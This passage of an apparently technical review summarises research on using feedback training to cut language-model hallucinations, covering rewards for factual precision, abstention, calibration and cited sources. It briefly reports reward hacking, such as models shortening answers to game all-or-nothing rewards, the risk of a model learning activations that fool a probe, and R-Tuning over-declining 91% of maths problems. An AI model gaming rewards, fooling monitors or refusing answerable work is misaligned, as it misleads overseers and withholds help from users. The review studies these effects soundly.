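The VeriScore and all-or-nothing rewards reduced errors on WildHallucinations about equally, but only the VeriScore reward badly damaged general quality. Chen, Asai and colleagues conclude that partial credit encourages reward hacking. But their VeriScore reward seems to have lacked the relevance term that fixed this problem for the Meta team, so the comparison does not show that all-or-nothing scoring beats the full three-part reward. Chen, Asai and colleagues also stopped training if a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any general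 benchmark, yet the VeriScore model lost 23% on AlpacaEval, so the rule may not have protected both models equally.

On biographies, the all-or-nothing reward cut the average number of claims from 30.0 to 13.6. Correct claims barely changed, going from 8.8 to 8.6, while incorrect claims fell from about 21 to 5.

Training also left the model's knowledge largely intact and mainly changed when it answered. When the model had to give its best guess on every short question, accuracy went from 20.2% to 20.6% on PopQA, which asks about people, places and works, and from 48.2% to 48.8% on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. When it could say "I don't know", wrong answers on PopQA fell from 71.2% to 26.8%. The smaller Qwen3-4B matched its earlier score on PopQA but fell from 44.2% to 42.6% on GPQA.

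### Why all-or-nothing scoring shortens answers

If each claim in an answer has a 95% chance of passing, independently of the others, an answer with 30 claims earns the reward 21% of the time and one with 13 claims earns it 51% of the time. Adding a claim never improves the odds, so the reward gives the model no reason to pad its answers, but also no reason to include any true fact. The KL penalty preserves detail by keeping the model close to its original way of answering. One of the models learned to give brief, uninformative answers when the penalty had a weight of 0.001, and raising the weight to 0.003 prevented this.

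Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, used a similar reward and removed the KL penalty altogether. An answer earned the main reward only if a checker found support for every claim. Multiplying their claim counts by the share that were correct gives the following averages for Qwen3-4B:

| Test | Correct claims: before | After | Wrong claims: before | After |
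|---|---|---|---|---|
| Questions about a supplied document | 7.1 | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.3 |
| LongFact | 20.3 | 14.3 | 2.3 | 0.4 |
| Biographies | 4.8 | 6.1 | 11.8 | 1.9 |

On LongFact, where nine in ten claims were already correct, the model's answers lost six true claims and two false ones after training. On biographies, where most claims were wrong, training removed ten false claims and slightly increased the number of true ones. Xiaomi's MiMo-7B made fewer true claims on all three tests after training. The stricter answer-level score counted answers without any claims as correct, and the trained Qwen model declined to answer about 30% of the biography questions.

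Wang and colleagues tried several ways to make the answers longer. Rewarding the number of claims did so but gave the lowest accuracy. A bonus for being more informative than the original model hardly changed the number of claims, perhaps because the judge still rated the shorter, more accurate answers higher. They also tried giving partial credit for the share of supported claims. This gave slightly higher claim-level accuracy than all-or-nothing scoring, so the large reductions in error do not depend on withholding partial credit.

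### When the reward model has to guess

Checking every new answer against documents is expensive, and Kang and colleagues considered it impractical when they did their experiments. They instead trained a reward model to predict an answer's score without looking anything up. An answer gained 2 points for each claim that FActScore judged true and lost 3 for each it judged false, as in their trivia experiment.

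This reward model and the model it scored were both versions of Llama 2 7B, so both had gaps in their knowledge. The reward model's scores for unfamiliar claims depended on its training examples. Kang and colleagues compared two sets of examples for the same prompts, one written by GPT-3.5, a more knowledgeable model, and the other by Llama 2. Many of GPT-3.5's statements were true but beyond what Llama 2 could verify, and a reward model trained on them gave high scores to unfamiliar claims in general. Llama 2's statements about unfamiliar subjects were mostly false, so the reward model trained on them, which Kang and colleagues call "conservative", learned to score such claims low.

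Everything else about the reinforcement learning was the same, and both runs started from the same SFT model. The shares of facts that were true came out as follows:

| Task | SFT | Reward model trained on GPT-3.5's answers | Conservative reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biographies | 47% | 53% | 64% |
| Film and book plots | 45% | 54% | 80% |

With the conservative reward model, the number of true facts per answer was the same as or higher than with SFT, and the number of false facts fell at every level of familiarity. The two reward models led to about the same number of true facts, so their results differed almost entirely in the number of false ones. This is strong evidence that an evaluator's errors matter, because the team changed only how the evaluator guessed.

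In the published examples, answers become vaguer when the model knows less. Asked about *Sam and Friends*, the SFT model invented a small yellow dog who lives with a boy named Jimmy. The model trained with the conservative reward described a series of short films featuring puppets. FActScore marked "short films" as false, but the rest was right. FActScore both labelled the reward model's training data and measured the outcome, so this experiment has the same weakness as the DPO studies that trained and tested with one kind of checker.

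### Letting the model check its own claims

In *On-Policy Self-Alignment with Fine-grained Knowledge Feedback for Hallucination Mitigation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) used the model being trained as its own fact-checker. Their method, RLFH, has the model split its answer into individual statements and compare each with passages from Wikipedia. The model labels each statement correct, wrong or too vague to verify, notes whether it was hedged, and rates how informative it is from 1 to 5. Each statement gets its own reward, placed at the word where the statement ends, so training can discourage a false birth year without also discouraging the true sentence before it.

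The team trained on 10,000 questions from HotpotQA, a question-answering dataset, and tested on new HotpotQA questions and two other datasets. Each cell gives the number of correct and wrong claims per answer, as counted by Qwen2.5-72B, a much larger model.

| Model | HotpotQA | SQuADv2 | Biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, before | 4.6 / 2.4 | 22.8 / 6.0 | 17.6 / 12.5 |
| After RLFH, judging itself | 6.2 / 2.1 | 21.2 / 5.3 | 17.3 / 11.0 |
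| After RLFH, judged by Qwen2.5-7B | 2.9 / 1.1 | 10.4 / 2.5 | 6.8 / 2.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, before | 9.1 / 4.8 | 21.1 / 4.8 | 20.9 / 23.1 |
| After RLFH, judging itself | 7.3 / 3.7 | 17.3 / 3.6 | 17.5 / 15.5 |

For Llama, true claims rose on HotpotQA and fell slightly on the other two datasets. For Qwen, they fell on all three, and the share of biography requests it answered dropped from 73% to 59%. Wrong claims fell for both models on all three datasets. Average precision rose modestly, from 63.9% to 68.6% for Llama and from 63.8% to 66.8% for Qwen.

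Changing the judge affected how much Llama said much more than it affected precision. With Qwen2.5-7B as the judge, average precision was 67.9%, nearly the same as when Llama judged itself, but Llama's biographies contained 6.8 true claims instead of 17.3. Wen, Lou and colleagues compare the judges by precision, which doesn't reflect this difference. Two judges can lead to similar precision even when training with one of them makes the model leave out more than half of the true claims it could have made.

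Rewarding single statements also helped. When the team combined all the feedback into one score per answer, Llama's average precision was 64.7%. The team acknowledges that a model checking its own work may write something false and then approve it. The Wikipedia passages limit this risk because the model compares texts instead of relying on its memory, but they do not help if the model misreads them.

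### Scoring claims from internal activations

A model may contain information about whether a claim is false even when it states the claim confidently. In *Features as Rewards* (2026), Prasad, Watts and colleagues at the interpretability company Goodfire tried to use this information as the training signal, working with Google's Gemma-3-12B-IT. They used probes, small classifiers that read a network's internal activations while it processes text.

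To provide training examples for the probes, Gemini 2.5 Pro, with web search, judged about five million claims from Gemma's answers, and the probes learned to predict its verdicts. During reinforcement learning, one probe located the claims in an answer and another estimated how likely each was to be false. When the estimate reached 70%, the model had to reconsider the claim in a separate exchange and choose to keep, correct or withdraw it. Two more probes scored the corrections and withdrawals, and these scores, after some checks on readability and substance, were the reward. The training therefore rewarded the model only for repairing mistakes it had already made.

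The probes were cheap. Scoring the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, against an estimated $344,000 for using Gemini with web search.

Prasad and colleagues report 58% fewer hallucinations, but most of that figure describes a system of model and probes working together:

- 10 points came from the trained model making fewer false claims in its ordinary answers.
- 35 points came from inserting repairs into the answer while the model was still writing it, which made the rest of the answer more accurate.
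- 13 points came from the repairs themselves.

The untrained Gemma, with the same probes and inserted repairs, achieved a reduction of roughly 31%, so about half of the headline effect does not depend on feedback training of the model. The 10-point figure is the one to compare with the other experiments' results, and it is smaller than most of them.

The trained model made about as many checkable claims per answer on its own as before (63.4 compared with 63.6), so the improvement did not come from saying less, and true claims probably held steady or rose a little. With inserted repairs, the total fell by 4.5 to 59.1. Gemma made about 15 unsupported claims per answer in the training data, and removing 45% of those would lower the total by nearly seven. True claims therefore probably did not fall with repairs either, although this is an estimate from totals, not a direct count. Gemini rated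 the trained model's ordinary answers better than the original's about half the time (50.9%), so there was no sign of the damage to quality that VeriScore rewards caused.

The same Gemini procedure labelled the training data and graded the results. Prasad and colleagues audited samples by hand, but a consistent error by Gemini would still count as an improvement. A more basic worry is that a model trained against a probe may learn to produce activations that fool the probe. The team ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model to make this harder. The quality of repairs was still improving late in training, but they accept that this might change with longer training.

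### Rewarding what an answer should contain

Counting true claims does not show whether an answer includes the important ones. In *From Refuse to Richness*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) gave each training question a rubric, which is a checklist of required and optional points. GPT-5.4 and a Gemini model each drafted a rubric, and a third model merged them. An answer earns up to 0.8 for covering the required points and, if it covers all of them, up to 0.2 more for the optional ones.

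They compared five rewards, four of which appear below. Grounding is the share of answers with no unsupported sentences, and coverage is the rubric score. The claim count includes false claims.

| | Qwen3-4B: grounding | Coverage | Claims | DeepSeek 8B: grounding | Coverage | Claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 21% | 0.46 | 16.0 | 21% | 0.36 | 19.4 |
| Grounding | 41% | 0.33 | 11.7 | 51% | 0.16 | 8.6 |
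| Grounding, detail and relevance | 31% | 0.42 | 19.9 | 50% | 0.22 | 8.9 |
| Rubric | 10% | 0.55 | 36.0 | 15% | 0.53 | 34.5 |
| Grounding, rubric and relevance | 27% | 0.50 | 24.9 | 38% | 0.46 | 17.8 |

Rewarding grounding alone roughly doubled the share of fully supported answers, but the answers covered less of what the questions asked. In early runs with the DeepSeek model, answers shrank within a few training steps, so the team had to penalize very short ones. Rewarding the rubric alone produced long answers that covered a great deal but usually contained at least one unsupported sentence.

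The reward in the third row takes its detail and relevance terms from the Meta reward but replaces precision with all-or-nothing grounding. The detail term is a general bonus that does not identify which details are missing. Adding the two terms restored the number of claims for Qwen but not for DeepSeek, and coverage stayed below the original level for both.

The combined reward in the last row adds the parts together:

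$$R=0.5\,G+0.4\,C+0.1\,W$$

*G* is 1 if the answer has no unsupported sentence and 0 otherwise, *C* is coverage, and *W* is again 1 if the answer beats the original model's. A complete answer with one unsupported sentence can still receive 0.5, whereas the grounding reward would give it 0. The combined reward improved both grounding and coverage for both models. It also raised Qwen's win rate in creative-writing comparisons from 21% to 29%, while the grounding reward had lowered it to 11%.

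Coverage was part of the reward, so its increase partly reflects successful optimisation. The claim counts include both true and false claims, so they do not show whether the number of true claims rose. The grounding reward probably reduced that number for DeepSeek, whose answers lost more than half their claims. Coverage and grounding both rose under the combined reward, which suggests that Qwen stated more true and relevant things.

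Most of that gain came on questions with a supplied document. When the original Qwen model wrote biographies from memory, about 10% of its answers were fully supported, but after training with any of the rewards, fewer than 1% were. Wang and colleagues treat this test as a separate problem, limited by what the model learned in pretraining, but that limit cannot explain why the model did worse after training. The Qwen results are therefore evidence that these rewards improve how the model uses a source, not how well it recalls facts.

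## Training that rewards admitting uncertainty

Whether feedback training teaches a model to decline to answer depends on how the reward scores "I don't know". *TruthRL* (Wei, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by training the same models with two rewards that differ only in how they score that response.

### Why the two rewards teach different habits

The team, mostly at Meta and the University of Virginia, applied online reinforcement learning to two models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. The training questions came from CRAG, a collection of factual questions with web pages that may help answer them. The main reward gives +1 for a right answer, 0 for abstaining and −1 for a wrong answer. The binary reward used for comparison gives +1 for a right answer and −1 for either abstaining or a wrong answer.

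Training again favours the answers that score above their group's average. Suppose the model writes two answers, "I don't know" and a wrong name. Under the binary reward both score −1, which is also the average, so the model learns nothing from them. Under the three-way reward they score 0 and −1, with an average of −0.5, so training makes abstaining more likely and the wrong name less likely.

If the two answers are "I don't know" and the right name, the three-way reward scores them 0 and 1, so abstaining scores below average and becomes less likely. In larger groups, abstaining scores above average whenever wrong answers outnumber right ones, so training favors guessing only when the chance of being right is above 50%. Under the binary reward, abstaining can never score above average, and in the experiments this reward soon reduced abstention to almost zero.

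### Fewer wrong answers and almost as many right ones

Wei and colleagues tested the models on CRAG and three question sets not used in training. The table gives averages over all four for Llama-3.1-8B. The last column is the number of correct answers divided by the number of questions attempted.

| Llama-3.1-8B | Right | Wrong | Declined | Right when it answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **From memory** | | | | |
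| Original model | 32.1% | 53.1% | 14.8% | 38% |
| RLHF | 20.7% | 57.8% | 21.5% | 26% |
| R-Tuning | 19.9% | 33.5% | 46.6% | 37% |
| Binary reward | 36.7% | 63.3% | 0.0% | 37% |
| Three-way reward | 31.0% | 20.5% | 48.5% | 60% |
| **With retrieved documents** | | | | |
| Original model | 37.7% | 54.1% | 8.2% | 41% |
| RLHF | 42.9% | 49.6% | 7.5% | 46% |
| R-Tuning | 40.1% | 48.8% | 11.1% | 45% |
| Binary reward | 52.2% | 47.7% | 0.1% | 52% |
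| Three-way reward | 44.4% | 18.8% | 36.8% | 70% |

From memory, the three-way reward cut wrong answers by 32.6 percentage points and right answers by only 1.1. Accuracy on attempted questions rose from 38% to 60% because the model got better at choosing which questions to answer, with no sign that it learned new facts.

With retrieved documents, Llama's right answers also rose, from 37.7% to 44.4%, so it seems to have learned to use the documents better. Qwen2.5-7B's right answers fell slightly, from 38.6% to 37.6%, while its wrong answers dropped from 46.5% to 14.6%.

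The binary reward produced the most right answers in both settings. With documents, its accuracy was 52.2%, almost 8 points higher than with the three-way reward, but its rate of wrong answers was also 29 points higher. The three-way model is therefore the better choice if the harm from a wrong answer is more than about 0.27 times the benefit of a right one.

RLHF made Llama worse on both measures when it answered from memory and slightly better on both when it had documents. Wei and colleagues cite the InstructGPT paper for this baseline but do not describe whose preferences they used or how they trained the reward model. The results show that one version of RLHF was much less effective than a reward for abstaining, but they are weak evidence about preference training in general.

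The improvement also depends on model size. It was much smaller for the 70-billion-parameter Llama-3.3, partly because the larger model made fewer errors to begin with. Its wrong answers fell from 28.6% to 21.0%, while its right answers stayed at about 51%.

### Do the abstentions fall on the right questions?

A model that had only learned to sound cautious could also make fewer errors, since declining questions at random reduces them. Llama did better than random abstention would have. It answered 31% of questions correctly and 20.5% incorrectly. If it had reached the same abstention rate by dropping attempted questions at random, it would have answered about 19% correctly and 32% incorrectly.

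R-Tuning is close to a real example of choosing poorly which questions to decline. It uses supervised fine-tuning to teach a model to answer "I don't know" to every training question it got wrong in all 256 attempts. Answering from memory, the R-Tuning model declined almost as often as the three-way model, yet it was right on only 37% of the questions it attempted, no better than the original model. Part of the reason is that training on reference answers made the model's own answers less accurate. A model fine-tuned on the reference answers alone was right only 24.8% of the time.

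The most direct test would be to make the three-way model answer the questions it declined. The binary model's results are a rough substitute, because it started from the same model and answered every question, getting 36.7% right from memory. If the three-way model could match that overall accuracy when forced to guess, it would be right on about 12% of the questions it declined, compared with 60% of those it answered. The 12% figure is an estimate, because the two rewards may have changed the models' abilities in different ways. It is consistent with the forced-guess test of all-or-nothing fact-checking, in which accuracy barely changed.

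Wei and colleagues also picked out CRAG questions that almost no method answered correctly. The three-way model declined 84.5% of them and answered 15.5% wrongly, while the binary model was wrong on nearly all. On questions that offer two candidates, such as which of two things is larger, the original Llama gave 39.8% wrong answers and the three-way model gave 16.5%. Abstention rose by only 4 points there, so most of the drop in wrong answers came from answering more questions correctly.

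Training a model to abstain on trivia may also make it abstain in subjects where it doesn't need to. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the R-Tuning model declined 91.3%, while the three-way model declined only 2.7% and got slightly more right than before (84.6% against 83.0%).

### How much abstaining should earn

The team also varied the reward for abstaining. These results are for Llama on CRAG, with documents:

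| Reward for abstaining | Guessing threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

Raising the reward from −0.5 to 0 reduced wrong answers by 7.5 points and right answers by 1.1 points. Raising it again reduced wrong answers by another 3.6 points and right answers by another 6.1 points. The model's behaviour changed with the threshold in the expected direction, and each further reduction in errors came with a larger loss of right answers.

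Wei and colleagues conclude that 0 is the best reward for admitting uncertainty. But they score the models by right answers minus wrong ones, the same trade-off that a reward of 0 trains for. If a wrong answer did three times as much harm as a right one did good, the model trained with a reward of 0.5 would be better.

The checker matters at least as much. When the team replaced the judge model with a simple rule-based checker, Llama declined 96.4% of the questions and answered none correctly. The model probably learned to decline because the rules rejected correct answers whose wording differed from the reference, so answering was almost never rewarded.

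Training on fixed pairs worked less well. Wei and colleagues used DPO with "I don't know" as the preferred answer to questions beyond the model's knowledge. With documents available, one round left 51.1% of answers wrong. Repeating the process with fresh pairs lowered this to 31.7% by the third round, but it rose to 42.8% in the fourth. Adding a list of unknown questions to the three-way reward did not help, and the team thinks this is because the list went out of date as the model changed.

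### Making honest confidence the best strategy

A model that declines to answer when it is 45% sure of a diagnosis or a date may withhold something useful. It could instead answer and state its confidence, but GPT-4 became less calibrated after RLHF, which suggests that feedback training can damage this ability.

The loss of calibration may be more superficial than it looks. Band, Li and colleagues (2024) note in *Linguistic Calibration of Long-Form Generations* that temperature scaling largely fixes the poor calibration of RLHF models on multiple-choice questions. This method divides the model's raw scores by a constant before converting them into probabilities, which makes the model less confident overall but doesn't change how it ranks the options. The information needed for good calibration must therefore have survived the training. A 2023 paper by Tian and colleagues found that the confidence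 RLHF models state in words is better calibrated than the probabilities they assign to their answers.

Two scores are commonly used to evaluate stated confidence. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the confidence and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A wrong answer given with 90% confidence scores 0.81, and a right one scores 0.01. Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, weighted by the bin's size. Lower is better for both. ECE does not measure how well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones, so it should be reported with AUROC, which does.

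Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, turned the Brier score into a training reward. Their method, RLCR, has the model give an answer and a confidence *q*. The reward is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared gap between *q* and that outcome. If the answer has a probability *p* of being right, the expected reward is

$$p-\big[p(1-q)^2+(1-p)q^2\big]=p^2-(q-p)^2.$$

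The last term is a penalty that is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so the model always does best by stating its true chance of being right. The remaining term, *p*², is highest for the answer most likely to be right. A model with a 60% chance of being right earns an average reward of 0.36 if it states 60% confidence and 0.20 if it states 100%.

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier part alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an absurd answer and stating 0% confidence. Replacing the squared gap with the logarithmic score, another standard measure, causes the same problem even if the reward for correctness is kept. An answer with a 60% chance of being correct and a stated confidence of 60% would then score about −0.07 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence would score 0. The Brier penalty avoids this because it cannot exceed 1.

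### What the Brier reward changed

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. For two-thirds of the questions, they had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. They then tested it on similar questions and on six other datasets covering trivia, science, common sense and mathematics.

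| Qwen2.5-7B | HotpotQA: right | ECE | AUROC | Six other tests: right | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for correctness | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| The same, with a second model rating confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| Correctness and Brier reward | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

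The model trained for correctness alone was right 63% of the time, with an ECE of 0.37. These two figures add up to 1, as they would if the model claimed to be certain of every answer, and they also add up to 1 on the other tests. The model's AUROC of 0.50 is no better than chance.

Adding the Brier term lowered accuracy on HotpotQA by less than a point and almost eliminated the calibration error. The Brier-trained model also did better than a separate model of the same size trained to rate the answers. Asking the model to reason about its uncertainty accounts for only a little of the improvement in calibration. Asking the correctness-trained model to do this lowered its expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.37 to 0.34, while the Brier-trained model had an ECE of 0.09 without that reasoning.

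RLCR doesn't reduce the number of wrong answers by much, because the model always answers. It changes the confidence the model states with each answer, and an application could hide answers below a chosen confidence. With an AUROC just under 0.7, a strict filter would also hide many right answers.

The improvement was also weaker on unfamiliar tests, where the expected calibration error (ECE) was still large at 0.21. On those tests, the model sometimes gave contradictory answers to the same question in different attempts, with confidences that added up to more than 100%. In a version trained on mathematics, a short round of supervised fine-tuning before reinforcement learning gave the best calibration but cut accuracy on other subjects from 50.9% to 43.8%.

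### When training for correct answers removes refusals

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, studied how ordinary training for correctness affects the way models respond to questions that have no answer. They trained four models on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, rewarding only correct solutions. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined 30% of a set of unanswerable word problems before training and 8% afterwards. The other three models declined almost none after training. The researchers call this drop in refusals the "hallucination tax".

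Their remedy was to replace 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions. OpenAI's o3-mini wrote these by, for example, deleting a number that the solution needs. "I don't know" was the only reply that earned a reward on them. The results for two of the models, each compared with the same training without these problems, were:

| Share declined or right | Qwen2.5-7B: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable | Llama-3.1-8B: ordinary | With 10% unanswerable |
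|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable word problems, declined | 1% | 81% | 0% | 79% |
| Unanswerable factual questions, declined | 1% | 94% | 1% | 70% |
| GSM8K, right | 90% | 88% | 83% | 79% |
| MATH-500, right | 70% | 70% | 43% | 40% |

Accuracy usually fell by a few points, though it fell by 10 points for one model on a small set of competition problems. When half of the training problems were unanswerable, Qwen2.5-7B's average accuracy on solvable problems fell from about 55% to 45%. The smallest model, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly learned to decline mathematics problems when 10% of the training problems were unanswerable, and needed 30%.

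The factual results can't establish that the models learned to recognise the limits of their own knowledge, though Shi and colleagues take them as evidence of it. The test consists entirely of unanswerable questions, such as where all aliens are located, so a model that declined every factual question would score 100%. The models kept solving mathematics problems, so they weren't refusing everything, but nobody measured how often they declined factual questions they could have answered.

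Unlike the three-way reward, this reward gives "I don't know" a 0 on a solvable problem, the same as a wrong answer. The model therefore gains by declining only when the chance that the question is faulty is higher than its chance of answering correctly. This trains it to spot missing information, which is useful but different from recognising that it has forgotten a fact such as a birthday. Some of the training signal was also wrong, since two of the authors checked a sample of o3-mini's problems and found that about 13% did not meet the standard for a good unanswerable question.

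### Expressing doubt about part of an answer

A biography can contain twenty claims the model has good grounds for and five it has guessed. Declining to write it loses all 25. *Only Say What You Know* tests a way to drop only the guesses, using a fact-checker's verdicts as labels for supervised training instead of as a reward. Building the training data takes four steps:

1. A reasoning model thinks through a question and answers it.
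2. VeriScore checks the claims in each step of the reasoning.
3. Each step gets a label, "reliable" or "unreliable", depending on the share of its claims that the search results support.
4. GPT-5 rewrites the answer, removing or softening anything that rests on unreliable steps and adding nothing new.

The model then learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the cautious answer without a search engine. VeriScore precision and recall, averaged over five sets of questions, were as follows.

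| | Precision: before | After | Recall: before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 55.1% | 64.1% | 75.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 60.2% | 70.8% | 79.4% | 73.1% |
| Qwen3-14B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 79.9% | 78.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 62.9% | 70.4% | 67.7% | 79.0% |

Precision rose by 7 to 11 points for all four models. Recall fell somewhat for the Qwen models and rose by 11 points for Llama. In a further step, a larger model corrected the smaller ones on their own answers, which recovered part of the lost recall for the two smaller Qwen models. The Qwen answers also became 56–63% shorter. Recall counts true details only up to a target number, so it would not reflect details lost from answers that had more than enough. The real loss of detail may therefore be larger than the table shows.

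Training a model to refuse whole answers did far worse. Qwen3-8B's combined score fell from 65.6 to 30.2 when it was trained to abstain, because a refused answer gets no credit for the true claims it might have contained. The drop reflects the scoring rule as well as the model, but the penalty is fair where a partly complete answer would have been useful.

The labels also seem to control what the model writes. When the researchers changed labels at random from "unreliable" to "reliable", the answers grew longer, and the opposite change made them shorter. The experiment measured only length, so it doesn't show whether the labels are right. In a separate comparison, the labels matched the fact-checker's verdicts better than an untrained model's judgments did. VeriScore supplied both the training labels and the final scores, so some of the gain may be specific to its criteria for a supported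 claim.

### Whether readers decide better

A confidence statement is useful only if readers can act on it. Band and colleagues trained for linguistic calibration, which they define as text letting a reader make calibrated forecasts about related questions.

In one study, researchers first had Llama 2 7B write many paragraphs on the same topic. Another model summarised these into one paragraph, stating each claim with confidence based on how often it appeared, and Llama learned to imitate the summaries. Then, in reinforcement learning, a simulated reader saw a new paragraph from Llama and assigned probabilities to possible answers to a trivia question. The reward was the logarithm of the probability assigned to the true answer. The logarithmic score is safe here because it applies to the true answer, not to whichever answer the model chose, so a deliberately false paragraph would leave the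 true answer with little probability and earn a very low reward.

The comparison model was trained on the same questions but rewarded only for factual correctness. In tests with human readers, those who read the confidence-trained model's paragraphs made much better calibrated forecasts and were at least as accurate. With simulated readers, the advantage carried over to science and biomedical questions. The small model's readers were about as well calibrated as readers of GPT-4's answers, although GPT-4 was far more accurate.

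The model also got a larger share of claims right than the comparison model when writing biographies, a task it had not been trained on. Band and colleagues attribute this to the model making less precise claims, which are easier to get right. In an example about the racing-car designer Rory Byrne, the model was "uncertain whether he was born in Ireland or Scotland". Readers can tell from the hedge not to rely on the sentence, but they can't learn from it that he was born in South Africa.

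The readers were told to ignore what they already knew, and they made forecasts rather than real choices. Calibrated forecasts support good decisions in theory, but people may not use a stated 60% the way the theory assumes.

*LACIE* (Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal, 2024) measured something closer to a decision by asking people whether they would accept an answer. The researchers trained a model with DPO on pairs of responses to 10,000 trivia questions. A second model, acting as the listener, judged how convincing each response sounded. The final answer was hidden, so the listener had to rely on tone and detail. The training ranked right answers that the listener accepted and wrong answers that it rejected highest, followed by right answers that it rejected, and then wrong answers that it accepted.

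People accepted 47% fewer wrong answers from the model after it was trained, and about as many right ones. The trained model hedged more when it was likely to be wrong and declined to answer more often. When it was right, it used an authoritative tone and gave more detail. Its truthfulness on TruthfulQA rose by 28 percentage points, but some of that gain may come from declining to answer. The human test used only 100 trivia questions, so it is weak evidence of how people would treat advice on their health or money.

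Stengel-Eskin and colleagues' result is almost the reverse of Wen, Zhong and colleagues' finding that training on human approval made raters accept more wrong answers. Both experiments taught a model to sound convincing, but Stengel-Eskin and colleagues had the correct answers and rewarded a convincing tone only when the answer was right. As a result, a convincing tone became a better sign that an answer was correct. This method is possible for trivia because an answer key exists.

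## Feedback on answers that cite their sources

Most questions people ask a chatbot have no answer key, and a rater who isn't an expert can't tell whether an answer about contract law is right. If the answer quotes its source, the rater only has to judge whether the quotation supports the claim, which takes careful reading but no knowledge of the subject. In the shopping experiment, this would be like showing the shopper the product's specifications.

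Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021), in *WebGPT*, argued that this also makes ratings less noisy, because it is easier to write a clear procedure for checking a claim against a source than for deciding whether it is true. But the rater is then judging whether the cited text gives good reason to believe the claim, and a claim can meet that standard and still be false. Rewarding support therefore makes a model more accurate only if supported claims are usually true.

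### Three early systems

WebGPT was a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to use a text-only web browser. At each step it issued a command, such as searching Bing, following a link or quoting a passage. Once it stopped browsing, it wrote an answer from the passages it had quoted. It learned the commands by imitating about 6,000 demonstrations of people using the same browser to answer questions. Most of the questions came from ELI5, a Reddit forum where users ask for simple explanations. People then made about 21,500 comparisons between pairs of answers, and OpenAI used most of these comparisons to train a reward model.

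Each comparison took about ten minutes. In the full procedure, raters judged how trustworthy the sources were and marked how well they supported each claim, although most of these steps were usually optional. Raters then chose the more useful answer, considering unsupported information first. They did no research of their own. A claim counted as supported if a reliable reference backed it up or if it was common knowledge.

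*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a DeepMind system that searched in a simpler way. It sent the user's question to Google, read the results and wrote an answer with one quotation. Software restricted the quotation to exact text from the page, so the model could not invent one. The team first prompted Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model, to write answers with quotations, and kept about 5,000 good ones for supervised fine-tuning. A reward model trained on about 33,000 rated pairs of answers then guided reinforcement learning. The team repeated this cycle six times, each time collecting ratings of answers from its best current models.

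Raters first decided whether an answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply to the question. They then decided whether it was supported, meaning that the quotation alone convinced them that the whole answer was true. If they already knew that an answer was false, they had to mark it unsupported. The reward model received the same answer and quotation as the raters, without the rest of the page.

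DeepMind's next system, Sparrow, applied the method to conversations. In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) showed raters four possible replies at each turn, two of them based on a web search. Raters answered similar questions about support and plausibility, then picked the best reply. In separate conversations, raters tried to make the model break one of 23 rules, such as the rule against giving financial advice. Reinforcement learning rewarded replies that raters would probably prefer and that followed the rules.

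### What search, imitation, selection and reinforcement learning each added

All three systems could also generate several answers and keep the one with the highest reward-model score. This selection step uses human feedback but doesn't change the model, so it shouldn't count as an effect of feedback training. Menick and colleagues report results with and without the step. The table gives the share of GopherCite's answers that raters found both supported and plausible.

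| GopherCite | Short factual questions | ELI5 questions |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation, one answer | 50.4% | 36.4% |
| Reinforcement learning, one answer | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Imitation, best of 64 | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Reinforcement learning added about 10 percentage points on both the short questions and the ELI5 questions. Picking the best of 64 answers added 30 points on the short questions and 21 on the ELI5 questions. Each test had only about 120 questions, so the margin of error is around 7 points. On the short questions, picking the best answer helped less after reinforcement learning, perhaps because training had made the answers less varied.

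The reward model's scores also worked well for choosing which questions to decline. When GopherCite answered only the 70% of questions with the highest scores, more than 90% of its short answers and 80% of its longer ones were supported and plausible.

WebGPT's results follow the same pattern. Raters preferred the best of 64 answers to a single answer from the imitation-trained model 68% of the time. They preferred answers from the model trained with reinforcement learning only 58% of the time. Nakano and colleagues first saw a larger gap between the reinforcement learning and imitation models, but much of it closed when they tuned the imitation step more carefully. Sparrow's replies with evidence were supported and plausible 78% of the time when it chose the best of eight. The figure was 76% with imitation instead of reinforcement learning, and 71% with prompting alone.

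None of these percentages measures whether the answers were correct, but Nakano and colleagues measured accuracy on TriviaQA. GPT-3 alone got 58.7% of questions right, and GPT-3 with WebGPT's help got 69.5%. That version of WebGPT had learned only from demonstrations, so the whole gain came from search and imitation.

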